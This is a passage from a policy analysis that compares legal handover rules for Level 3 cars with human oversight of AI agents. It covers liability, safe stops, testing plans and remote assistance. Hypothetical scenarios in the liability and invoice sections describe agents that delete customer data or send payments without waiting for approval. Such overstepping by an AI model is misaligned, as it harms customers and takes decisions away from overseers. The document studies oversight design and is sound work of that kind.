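But the British immunity would not have protected the Tempe operator. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Uber's car needed such monitoring, so in Britain its operator would have had the ordinary responsibilities of a driver.

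The Act solves the problem only for people who are allowed to stop watching, although those who have to watch an automated system for hours have the harder job. It partly compensates by making it an offence for a business to market driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself. This may stop drivers from becoming supervisors without realising it, but it does not make supervision easier for those who know it is their job.

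Even in authorised cars, drivers' legal protection has two weaknesses. First, drivers bear the burden of proof and can usually meet it only with the help of the manufacturer's equipment. Second, a safe stop can go as designed but leave the car in a poor place. The driver might then face a court, even though the manufacturer chose how the car would stop and the government approved it.

### What the law says about AI agents

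No general law gives people who oversee AI agents a status like that of the user-in-charge. Courts and legislatures have instead mostly addressed whether a company can avoid responsibility by blaming the AI.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

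This was a ruling on a small claim, and other courts do not have to follow it. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent could have issued the refund. But the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an action, since a company that lets an agent pay people has chosen to act through it.

California's AB 316 makes a similar principle law. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and they may argue that someone else shares the fault.

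The last option matters most for overseers, because the law prevents a developer from blaming the agent but not from blaming the clerk who failed to answer the agent's request. Developers who can't use the first excuse may be more inclined to use the second.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives some injured people a stronger claim. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was negligent. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases it may presume the defect or the causal link. A deployer that substantially modifies an agent outside the developer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

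The directive also limits a developer's ability to avoid liability by blaming a human operator. Suppose an online storage company's agent asks a technician whether to delete an account, gets no answer and deletes a customer's family photos. If a defect in the agent contributed to the loss, the technician's silence does not reduce what the developer owes the customer, though the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the storage company afterwards. If the customer had ignored the request instead, a court could reduce the compensation.

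Much of the harm that office agents do falls outside the directive. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses or for property and data used only for professional purposes. Companies cannot claim under it at all. A business whose agent pays a fraudster would have to rely on national negligence law or on its contract with the developer, which may limit the developer's liability to a small sum.

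### A payment at five moments

The invoice agent from the earlier sections shows how the car's five moments apply to a payment. A fraudster poses as a supplier and sends new bank details for a $3,800 invoice. This time the payment software has no block on changed accounts, so the agent can send the money at any time. If the agent asks the clerk, the clerk has an hour to answer.

| When the money leaves | What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
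|---|---|---|
| Before any escalation | The agent does not notice the new account | The company, and the developer if it had promised such a check |
| 20 minutes into the hour | The agent asks the clerk, then pays without waiting | The developer if the agent malfunctioned, or the company if it set the agent up badly |
| Just after the hour | The agent treats silence as approval | Whoever chose that default |
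| During the safe stop | The agent clears its queue by sending the payments instead of cancelling them | Whoever designed the stop |
| One minute after the clerk takes over | A payment that the agent had already scheduled goes out | The same parties as before, unless a careful clerk would have cancelled it in time |

The right-hand column concerns how the loss should be divided among the company, the developer and the clerk. In all five cases, the company normally still owes the supplier $3,800 because it paid the wrong person. As under the insurer-pays-first rule, the supplier doesn't have to find out which part of the arrangement failed. But the company pays out of its own funds unless it has bought insurance, which the law generally doesn't require for agents.

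The deadline matters less here than in the car, because the agent can keep holding the payment. If the agent sends the money after an hour without a reply, somebody configured it to do so, and that person's decision caused the loss more directly than the clerk's absence did.

The last row needs a rule like section 47(3). A clerk who takes over from a broken agent may inherit 40 half-finished payments, some already at the bank. If the clerk is responsible for everything that happens after they click "take over", it is sensible for them never to take over. A deployer should tell its overseers in writing that they are responsible only for what they do with the work they inherit, and that their actions will be judged by what a careful person could have found out in the time available.

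### Whether silence should shift responsibility

A rule for agents could state that an unanswered escalation does not by itself make the overseer responsible for what the agent does next. This differs from the British rule for drivers, so it needs justification.

The main reason not to hold people responsible when they miss an agent's request is that the deployer controls nearly everything that determines whether anybody answers. It decides how many agents each person oversees, how long they have to reply, which channel the requests use and what happens if there is no reply. Suppose an agent sends 100 requests a day and people answer 90% of them in time. Over 250 working days, 2,500 requests go unanswered. If not answering made people responsible, the deployer could shift responsibility for 2,500 decisions a year to its staff without making the agent any safer, and it could shift even more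 by shortening the deadline.

A driver is in one car and chose to switch the system on, and the car has been checking that they are available. The demand to take over is hard to miss, and it can go to nobody else. An AI agent's overseer, by contrast, may receive the request during a lunch break, among many other messages.

The rule faces serious objections. Overseers who know they won't be penalized for not responding may respond less often, and the prospect of prosecution presumably keeps some drivers awake at the wheel. People in other jobs are also held responsible for not responding. An on-call hospital doctor who ignores an urgent page can't excuse themselves by saying they never made a decision.

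The words "by itself" in the proposed rule address much of this. The doctor is responsible because they accepted a specific duty, had the training and authority to carry it out, and failed to do so without a good reason. An overseer who saw and understood a request but left it unanswered to spite a colleague would also be responsible. The rule protects only a person about whom we know nothing except that they did not reply. An employer can still discipline a clerk who keeps ignoring requests, after checking that the workload was reasonable.

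If asking a person never reduces the deployer's responsibility, the deployer may see too little benefit in asking and build an agent that doesn't ask. The best answer is to give the deployer credit for how well it arranged the handover, not for the overseer's failure to reply. A deployer that sent a clear request in good time to a rested overseer, and then stopped the agent safely, has evidence that it took reasonable care. This evidence would help it defend against a negligence claim, whether or not the overseer replied. It would help less under strict liability, where the deployer benefits from asking because fewer things go wrong.

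The rule also works poorly when the overseer is another business. Suppose a bookkeeping service runs the agent, and its client, a building firm, has agreed to approve unusual payments within a day. If the firm never answers and a supplier charges a late fee, making the bookkeeper pay it seems unfair. Businesses should be able to agree to divide the loss differently, provided the client has real control over the decision and the agreement does not reduce the rights of outsiders such as the supplier.

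For employees and consumers, the rule is a better default than the driver's deadline. A legislature that wanted exceptions could borrow the conditions in section 7 of the British Act: the overseer could perceive the request, had enough time to prepare and decide, received a further alert when the time ran out, and could rely on the agent to handle a lack of response safely. The British Act puts much of the burden of proof on the driver, who was in the car when it crashed. For agents, the deployer should have to prove that it met the conditions, because it holds the log and an overseer who never saw the request has little evidence to offer.

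## Writing the duties into law and checking that they are met

A deployer that has to prove it arranged a handover properly can do so more easily if somebody tested the arrangement before anything went wrong. Vehicle regulators handle such testing in two ways. Under type approval, which EU countries use, an authority must test and approve a type of car before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, as Sidley explains, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator can investigate later and seek a recall.

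Self-certification works best when a rule, such as a minimum wait of 10 seconds, is specific enough that the manufacturer and the regulator would get the same result from the same test. If the rule is to stop where the risk is lowest, two engineers could watch the same stop and disagree about whether the car complied, and the manufacturer's opinion would prevail until there was a crash or a complaint. Many handover duties are this general, so approval before sale suits them better. The main weakness of approval is that the authority judges the car before ordinary drivers have used it. Regulation 157 therefore keeps the manufacturer responsible for safety after approval, throughout the system's life.

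### How assessors test a handover under Regulation 157

The regulation combines an audit, track tests and drives on public roads. In the audit, the manufacturer explains how it analysed hazards, including drivers who misunderstand or misuse the system. It must show that the system will not increase overall risk compared with manually driven cars. The authority spot-checks hazards instead of repeating the whole analysis. It also simulates a fault in at least one component but does not test several failures at once, so evidence on combined failures comes from the manufacturer.

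Annex 5 of the United Nations text lists the handover checks. The manufacturer demonstrates them in the audit, and the authority verifies them on the track or the road.

| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| A planned or unplanned event requires a handover | Issue a transition demand |
| The driver leaves the seat or unbuckles | Issue a transition demand |
| A fault appears | Issue a transition demand |
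| The driver ignores the demand | Strengthen the warning, then begin a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| The driver takes the wheel during the demand or the manoeuvre | Hand over control |
| The driver never responds | Stop with the hazard lights on, and block reactivation |

Assessors may induce faults or bring the car to its operating limits. They choose the speed, lane curvature and other conditions, and record them so that others can repeat the test. The pass criteria come from the regulation's main text and apply to any combination of conditions in which the system is designed to work, so a manufacturer can't prepare for one known test.

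But the annex does not say how often an assessor must repeat each handover check. A car that failed to detect an unbuckled driver one time in 20 would have a 95% chance of passing a single trial.

The road tests use a car without faults and add less than one might expect. They must check that the driver can override the system with the steering wheel, the accelerator and the brake, and that the system refuses to switch on in a city. The end of a motorway, roadworks and toll stations are typical reasons for a handover, but testing the approach to them is only recommended. Emergency crews directing traffic, which the SAE gives as an example of a Level 3 system reaching its limits, are on a list of extra scenarios. The authority assesses these only if it sees a reason to, and it may do so from documents alone.

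### The safety case in the 2026 rules

The 2026 UN rules rely partly on the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its procedure for finding and fixing hazards from design onwards. The system undergoes regular internal and external audits. For handovers, it should specify who can order a longer waiting time if drivers are slower than expected. Regulation 157 already requires such a system, and in September the responsible UN working party adopted amendments to those provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

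Under Regulation 185, a type approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Countries that adopt the parallel global regulation may designate a different assessor.

A manufacturer claiming that drivers have enough time to take over might argue that 95% of drivers in its trials were steering steadily within 11 seconds, that the car waits 15 seconds, and that it stops safely if the driver hasn't taken over by then. The evidence would be the trial data and records of the stops. An assessor should ask whether the trials included older drivers and whether any of the stops took place in heavy rain.

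The assessor can also run tests to confirm the claims. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, if the car appears to fail a test, the assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which runs the same test. If the manufacturer gets the same result, it develops a remedy and provides evidence that the remedy works. If not, the assessor and manufacturer discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

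This is fair to a manufacturer whose car failed because of faulty test equipment. It is less suitable for takeovers, because a second group of drivers may do better by luck. If four of 40 drivers failed in the assessor's test and none of 40 failed in the manufacturer's, the sensible estimate is four failures in 80.

In October the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no specific assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. Drafters of rules for AI agents can avoid this by writing each duty and its check together.

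### Tests with real users and reports from the road

Regulation 157 mentions tests with real end users only as one example of suitable evidence. The draft guidance for the 2026 rules goes further by proposing that test users be representative and that their number be justified. A user test of a handover should show that people notice the demand, take control in time, drive adequately afterwards, and know throughout whether they or the car is driving. Testers need to ask each participant directly who they thought was driving, because somebody who wrongly thinks the car is still steering may hold the wheel steadily for a few seconds.

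Even a good trial produces far less evidence than a fleet in daily use, so the new rules also require manufacturers to monitor their cars continuously after sale and report safety-relevant events. These requirements still have the gap already described for stops in unsafe places.

Learning only from crashes is slow, so the European Commission has proposed that manufacturers also track warning signs such as near misses. It tested two measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832.

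These measures describe traffic rather than handovers, which need their own warning signs, such as how often drivers take the wheel in the last second before the deadline. A deployer of AI agents could likewise count the requests that overseers answer in the final minute, or the approvals reversed within an hour. A rising count would show, before anyone missed a deadline, that the waiting time was becoming too short.

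### The British timetable and American guidance

The UK's 2024 Act depends on regulations that the government has yet to make. PACTS, a British transport safety organisation, lists the remaining steps in order but without dates. The government is to consult on the main regulations before it publishes its Statement of Safety Principles, which will guide authorisation. PACTS puts that publication at the same stage as the entry into force of the UN rules, which suggests early 2027 at the earliest. The main regulations and the rules on fines come last. The government says it aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

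The draft principles cover traffic rules, hazards, operating within defined limits and the protection of vulnerable road users, among other things. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry association ITS UK called them a strong and sensible foundation. Until the main regulations are in place, nobody can obtain the authorisation on which a driver's immunity depends.

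The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with a comment period that opened on 31 July 2026, runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended. It plans to publish draft chapters one at a time and combine them at the end, so the complete guidance is unlikely before late 2027. Possible chapters include the safety case, the human-machine interface, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

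### What existing rules require of agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to arrange a handover. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

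Compared with Regulation 157, Article 14 has a large gap because it does not expressly require an agent to ask for help, wait a certain time or stop if nobody answers. Its safe stop begins when a person presses the button, whereas a car's minimum risk manoeuvre begins because nobody has responded. The only relevant number in the article is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

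These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but this year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale. The Act is therefore closer to American self-certification than to type approval, even though the duties in Article 14 are general, which makes them hard to self-certify.

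In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary. The framework advises organisations to decide in advance which steps need human approval, such as irreversible or high-stakes actions, and to check regularly that the oversight still works.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agents that covers industry-led standards, shared protocols, and agent security and identity. The initiative could help establish which agent made a request and what it had permission to do, but it does not set rules for the person who answers the request.

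The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could examine whether a company's own agents stop safely, but only if the standards or the contract cover this.

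| Measure | Who it covers | Binding? | Figure for readiness, waiting time or safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, with related duties for deployers | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Two people for remote biometric identification; otherwise none |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that build or use agents | No | None |
| NIST's initiative | Nobody directly; developers may adopt the standards | No | None |
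| White House accord | Six companies | No | None so far |

A company whose agent pays invoices can therefore comply with everything in the table and still let the agent treat silence as approval.

### Why vehicle approval is hard to copy

In type approval, the authority examines one car and assumes that its findings apply to thousands of others. Regulation 157 defines a vehicle type as cars whose automated systems do not differ in essential aspects. Two companies that use the same AI model may give it different instructions, tools and permissions, so the resulting agents can differ more than two models of car do.

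An authority could approve a specific use instead of a product. It would assess "paying invoices of up to $5,000 to existing suppliers, with these tools" and leave other uses of the model unapproved. The EU has taken this approach to driverless vehicles since 2022, according to EUR-Lex, allowing them for specific use cases and at first capping registrations at 1,500 of each type a year. Such a cap limits the damage while the regulator learns. For agents, a cap on the total value of payments would probably work better, since one agent can do the work of hundreds.

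Approving components could avoid repeating the same tests for every deployer. In October the United Kingdom and its approval agency examined this idea for driving systems that a supplier sells to several carmakers. They saw benefits in independent audits and fewer repeated assessments. But the requirements would be hard to divide, the supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear. An AI developer and its customers would face the same problems. For example, the developer can test whether a model tends to ask for help, but not whether a particular customer's accounts department answers.

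Frequent model updates are another problem, because an approval may cover a version that is no longer in use. Cars receive updates too, and Regulation 157 links each approval to an identification number for the software. A deployer could similarly keep using one version of a model and repeat the tests before switching to another. It can't do this if the developer changes a hosted model without notice, so the law would also have to require developers to announce changes and keep the old version available for a while.

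Deployers also change agents themselves. Few car owners install a new braking system, but an administrator can connect an agent to a second bank account with a few clicks. The AI Act partly deals with this by treating a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with the provider's duties. A rule for agents would be clearer if it listed the changes that count instead of relying on the word "substantial". It could require new tests after any change to the model, the tools, the permissions, the approval screen or the number of agents per overseer.

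Small companies may object that they cannot afford this. The developer could supply a ready-made set of tests, and the duty could apply only above a certain level of possible loss, so that a bakery whose agent can spend $200 a week would not need a safety case.

The lack of agreed test scenarios need not prevent assessors from testing agents. Vehicle regulators began approving cars before they had a complete set of scenarios, and they did not set up a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information until September 2026. The benchmarks of when agents ask for help are a starting point, although they do not test what agents do when a request goes unanswered or whether they can stop safely. Developers can train agents to pass public scenarios, so the assessor should publish the requirement and choose the test details privately, as in Annex 5.

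Under either approach, nobody can inspect a large AI model's reasoning the way they can inspect a braking circuit. Vehicle regulators now face this problem too. Japan has asked the UN group to consider special requirements for cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to reproduce or explain a mistake. Until investigators can do so, the evidence has to come mostly from testing the system's behavior.

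### A test plan for the invoice agent

The plan below covers the invoice agent from the earlier sections. The checks run on a copy of the payment system with a test bank account, except those in the third and fourth rows, which involve the company's real overseers at work. The pass levels are illustrative.

| Scenario | Trials | What counts as a failure | Failures allowed | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
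| Invoice with an unclear purpose | 300 | The agent does not escalate | 8 | Under 5% missed escalations |
| Ordinary invoice | 300 | The agent escalates anyway | 8 | Under 5% needless escalations |
| Request at a random time in working hours | 200 | Nobody answers within the hour | 12 | Under 10% unanswered |
| Planted fraud in the clerk's queue | 30 | The clerk approves it | 0 | Under 10% wrongly approved |
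| Nobody answers | 300 | The safe stop fails | 0 | Under 1% failed stops |
| The model, log or bank connection fails during a task | 60 | The safe stop fails | 0 | Under 5% failed stops |

A safe stop succeeds only if no payment leaves after the deadline, a late click on the expired request has no effect, the agent's list of unfinished payments matches the bank's, and the agent stays off until a person restarts it.

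The last column holds with 95% confidence. For the rows that allow no failures, the calculation is short. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
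| 10 | 26% or more |
| 30 | 10% or more |
| 60 | 5% or more |
| 300 | 1% or more |
| 3,000 | 0.1% or more |

A system that fails one time in four could therefore still make ten perfect stops in a demonstration. If the company's agents need 10 safe stops a day, or 2,500 in a working year, almost 25 stops a year could fail even after 300 clean trials.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real work. Running the same invoice 300 times mostly shows what the agent does with that invoice. The tester should vary the supplier, the wording, the amount and the point where the problem appears, and draw some cases from the company's past mistakes.

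The company must also set the number of trials in advance. If it repeats a failed test until the agent passes, a bad agent will eventually pass by luck. After a failure, it should correct the cause and start the trials again from zero, because the earlier successes came from a different version of the agent.

After a model update, software can rerun the tests in the first two and last two rows overnight. The tests with real overseers take weeks, but the company needs to repeat them only if the approval screen, the workload or the staff has changed.

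An arrangement can pass every row and still be less reliable as a whole than each of its parts. Suppose 1,000 fraudulent invoices with an unclear purpose arrive, no other control catches them, and every failure rate is just inside its limit. The agent misses 50 and escalates the other 950. Of those, 95 go unanswered, and the company pays about one of the 95 because the stop fails. The clerk answers the remaining 855 and approves about 86. In total, the company pays roughly 137 of the 1,000.

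The clerk's mistakes account for most of that number. Lowering the maximum rate of wrongly approved frauds from 10% to 2% would cut the total to about 68. But proving that the clerk meets the lower rate would take 149 planted frauds with no wrong approvals, and each one would take some of the clerk's attention. A lower payment limit at the bank would reduce the possible loss without adding to the clerk's work.

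## Deciding whether to rely on a human fallback

A lower payment limit protects the company even if the clerk approves every fraud. A rule-maker can take that idea further and consider how much a system should depend on a person at all. The rules can require a person to supervise the system constantly, require a person to step in when the system signals, or require the system to reach safety by itself. UN vehicle law now has rules for all three options.

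| | Constant supervision | Human fallback | Safety without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rule | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157, and ADSF-1 features under the 2026 rules | ADSF-2 features under the 2026 rules |
| Who has to notice trouble | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who acts on it | The driver | The driver, or the car if the driver doesn't respond | The car |
| Where the driver may look | At the road | At a film | Anywhere, if there is a driver at all |

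UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 driver assistance. It allows a manufacturer to sell a system that can't detect some of its own limits, as long as the manufacturer documents those limits and convinces the approval authority that the system is still safe to use. Regulation 157, by contrast, requires a Level 3 system to recognise every situation in which it has to give control back.

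Since a Level 2 car depends on the driver's attention, it has to react sooner when that attention lapses. In the original 2024 version, the car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds, and give a stronger warning within another three. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin to stop within 10 seconds of the stronger warning. The sequence takes 18 seconds at most, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 650 metres. A Level 3 car that used all the time allowed by Regulation 157 would take at least 55 seconds.

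UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and may then supervise it less. The German road safety council (DVR, 2025) still thinks such systems can make roads safer if manufacturers and drivers follow the rules, partly because the systems keep a safe distance.

An ADSF-2 feature can't rely on anyone paying attention. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent human driver. The World Forum also amended about ninety older regulations, partly to allow for cars without a steering wheel or pedals. If an ADSF-2 car does have a driver's seat, the person in it may ask to drive. Under an October proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car would start handing over control only if it determined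 that the person was available.

A supervisor may catch an error that the system has missed, such as a misread lane marking, but a fallback user watching a film almost certainly won't. A human fallback is therefore only as reliable as the system's ability to detect its own limits.

### The market record of Level 3

| Carmaker | Start | Speed or traffic limit | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
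| Honda | March 2021, Japan | Congested expressways | A limited run of 100 cars |
| Mercedes-Benz | May 2022, Germany; December 2023, United States | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h, in Germany; 40 mph (64 km/h) in the United States | Not offered in the revised 2026 S-Class |
| BMW | March 2024, Germany | 60 km/h | Not offered in the revised 7 Series |
| Stellantis | Never launched | Not applicable | Shelved by August 2025, according to insiders |
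| Changan | Permit in December 2025, Chongqing | 50 km/h | Limited to selected roads |
| Arcfox | Permit in December 2025, Beijing | 80 km/h | First three number plates within days |

Honda was the first carmaker to sell a certified Level 3 car, according to Electronic Design's *World's First Level 3 Self-Driving Production Car Now Available in Japan* (2021). Honda (2021) priced the car at 11 million yen and offered it only on lease.

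Mercedes got its first German approval in December 2021 (DW, *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*, 2021). Early American sales seem to have been tiny. In *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S*, Jones (2024) found through a public records request that California dealers had 65 of the cars on offer in April 2024 and had sold one. The cars had been on sale for only about four months, and Mercedes would not confirm any figures.

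The higher German limit came in December 2024. Until then, the system worked only in traffic jams and heavy traffic, according to TÜV Rheinland (2024), which tested the car. The update extended it to flowing traffic on the whole autobahn network, under certain conditions. Within about a year, Mercedes was planning a new S-Class without the system.

By contrast, China has granted Changan and Arcfox its first permits for Level 3 vehicles (China Daily, *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits*, 2025), and Beijing has issued the first three Level 3 license plates (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*, 2025). Volkswagen has since received permission for Level 3 road trials in Hefei (Vimal, *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China*, 2026). In the United States, GM plans to introduce eyes-off driving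 in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026).

### Why carmakers withdrew

The stated reasons are mostly commercial. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that too few customers wanted the system for it to be profitable, according to BMWBLOG. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and the American rules, which require it to seek certification state by state. At Stellantis, three insiders blamed high costs, technological challenges and doubts about demand, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). The company said only that demand was limited and the technology was ready. The "technological challenges" could include safety problems, but the insiders' account gives no details.

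Buyers' hesitation is easy to understand. BMW's system let drivers look away from the road, but it didn't work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C. It cost about €6,000, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, while BMW's newer Level 2 system costs €1,450 and works at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the older system's maximum speed.

Safety requirements explain part of the price. A Level 3 car has to keep driving through the transition period even if something breaks, and Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) says the company installs duplicate electrical, steering and braking systems. WardsAuto notes that the Level 2 replacement lacks this full duplication, and that adding it would be the main step in upgrading the car to Level 3. The carmakers may have withdrawn because profits were too low, but the cost of a safe fallback is one reason they were low.

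TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it. This is a consultancy's opinion about one product, and crash statistics can neither support nor refute it.

### Too few crashes to compare

Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 crashes that companies reported to the US regulator between July 2021 and June 2025. Only four involved Level 3 cars, all prototypes. The analysis was aimed at Levels 4 and 5, so it may have missed some Level 3 crashes.

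Whether four crashes is a good or bad record depends on how far the cars drove. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the data. The order also doesn't cover Germany or Japan, where carmakers first sold Level 3 cars.

Better reporting alone would not have helped much, because the fleets were so small. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash every 10 million km on the same roads. By the 3/*n* rule from the test plan, a Level 3 fleet would have to drive about 30 million km without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. If 1,000 cars each drove themselves for 3,000 km a year, this would take 10 years. The market record therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Level 3 is safe.

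There is more evidence about driverless cars. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's taxis crash less often per mile than human drivers in four American cities. The result shows that a system without a driver can do well in a suitable setting, but the study did not compare driverless cars with Level 3 cars on a motorway.

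### The argument for skipping Level 3

After a trial with its own employees, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, gave up on handovers and decided to build a car that never needs a human to take over. In 2012 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on the freeway and told them to keep watching the road. Cameras showed some of them using their phones, putting on make-up or napping. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that people in this state lose track of what is happening around them, which makes it hard to take over. Ford and Volvo also said around this time that they would skip Level 3.

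Google's employees were supposed to be supervising, so the trial is direct evidence only against Level 2. A Level 3 driver is allowed to use a screen, and a modern car would detect that the driver had fallen asleep. But Krafcik's point about lost awareness also applies to Level 3.

Skipping Level 3 also proved hard. In 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, its driverless car venture, and moved the money to Level 2 and Level 3 systems. A carmaker that rejects Level 3 but can't yet build a driverless car will probably sell a very capable Level 2 car, as Mercedes and BMW are now doing. That brings back the problem Google saw in its own employees, who stopped paying attention when they were supposed to be supervising the car.

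### Whether the person is still necessary

Defenders of Level 3 can reply that the car already has to handle a missed takeover, so the driver can add protection and does no harm by failing to respond. If so, it is unclear why the car needs the driver.

The answer depends on how dangerous the stop is. Let *s* be the chance that a safe stop leads to a crash, *h* the chance that a human takeover does, and *m* the share of demands that drivers miss. The risk per demand is then

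*m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *h*

with a driver, and *s* without one. The driver makes the car safer whenever *h* is smaller than *s*. Surprisingly, *m* doesn't affect this condition. It only affects the size of the benefit.

The earlier fleet issues 100,000 takeover demands a day, and drivers miss 5% of them. Suppose one in 100,000 takeovers leads to a crash, compared with one in 10,000 stops, because the car often stops in a motorway lane.

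| | Crashes a day with a driver | Crashes a day without one |
|---|---|---|
| Car often stops in a motorway lane | 1.45 | 10 |
| Car leaves the motorway and parks (stops 20 times safer) | 0.98 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the driver prevents most of the crashes. In the second, the driver causes more crashes than they prevent, so the car would do better to park without asking the driver to take over. The numbers are invented, but they show why a car's ability to stop by itself isn't enough to decide whether to rely on a human fallback. Stopping in a lane is acceptable as a rare last resort but far too dangerous to do every time it rains.

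The calculation treats the number of demands as fixed, which leaves out a drawback of the human fallback. A manufacturer that can always pass a problem to the driver has less reason to make problems rare.

### Remote assistance

Driverless cars also get help from people, but in a different way. Suppose a lorry blocks a driverless taxi's street. The taxi stops and sends a request to a control room for permission to cross the solid line to get past. A person there answers, and the taxi drives on by itself. If the connection fails, the taxi stays where it is.

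A Level 3 car requests help first and moves to a safe state only if nobody responds. The taxi is already in a safe position when it requests help, so a slow response usually causes only a delay. It can do more harm if, for example, the stationary taxi is blocking an ambulance.

The UN rules are still vague about this arrangement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* counts 19 references to remote functions in the 2026 text, which defines only remote termination. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed in October to sort the terms into four categories. The last column in the table below adds a counterpart for AI agents.

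| Category | What the remote person does | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated feature until somebody lifts the restriction | Withdrawing the agent's credentials |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles without driving them | Watching a dashboard of running agents |
| Remote assistance | Supplies information while the system keeps driving | Answering the agent's question |
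| Remote driving | Drives the vehicle from elsewhere | Finishing the agent's task by hand |

The distinction between remotely assisting a vehicle and remotely driving it matters most, because a driver needs a faster and more reliable connection than an assistant does. EU rules for fully automated vehicles make this distinction, stating that a remote intervention operator "shall not drive" the vehicle (quoted by the French transport authority DGITM, 2024).

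The British paper also raises the possibility of new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Such requirements would close a gap, since a car that can't continue without advice still depends on a person, even if it doesn't need one to stay safe.

Assistance also needs fewer people than constant supervision. If 200 taxis each send one question every two hours and each answer takes a minute, answering them takes 100 minutes of work an hour. Two people could just about keep up, and three or four could comfortably. Constantly supervising the same taxis would take 200 people.

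### The same choice for agents

An AI agent can ask for approval before every step, escalate only when something triggers a request, or work unattended within fixed limits.

An advantage of requiring approval for every step is that an agent can do nothing until somebody answers, whereas a supervised car keeps moving while the driver's mind wanders. Under Regulation 171, some lane changes also need approval, so the car proposes the change and stays in its lane if the driver doesn't confirm. But people soon stop reading what they approve, as Anthropic's testers showed.

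| | Approval of every step | Escalation | Unattended operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Works if every step can wait | Works if the risky step can wait, or if the harm is slower than the answer and the safe stop together | The only choice if the harm is faster than any answer |
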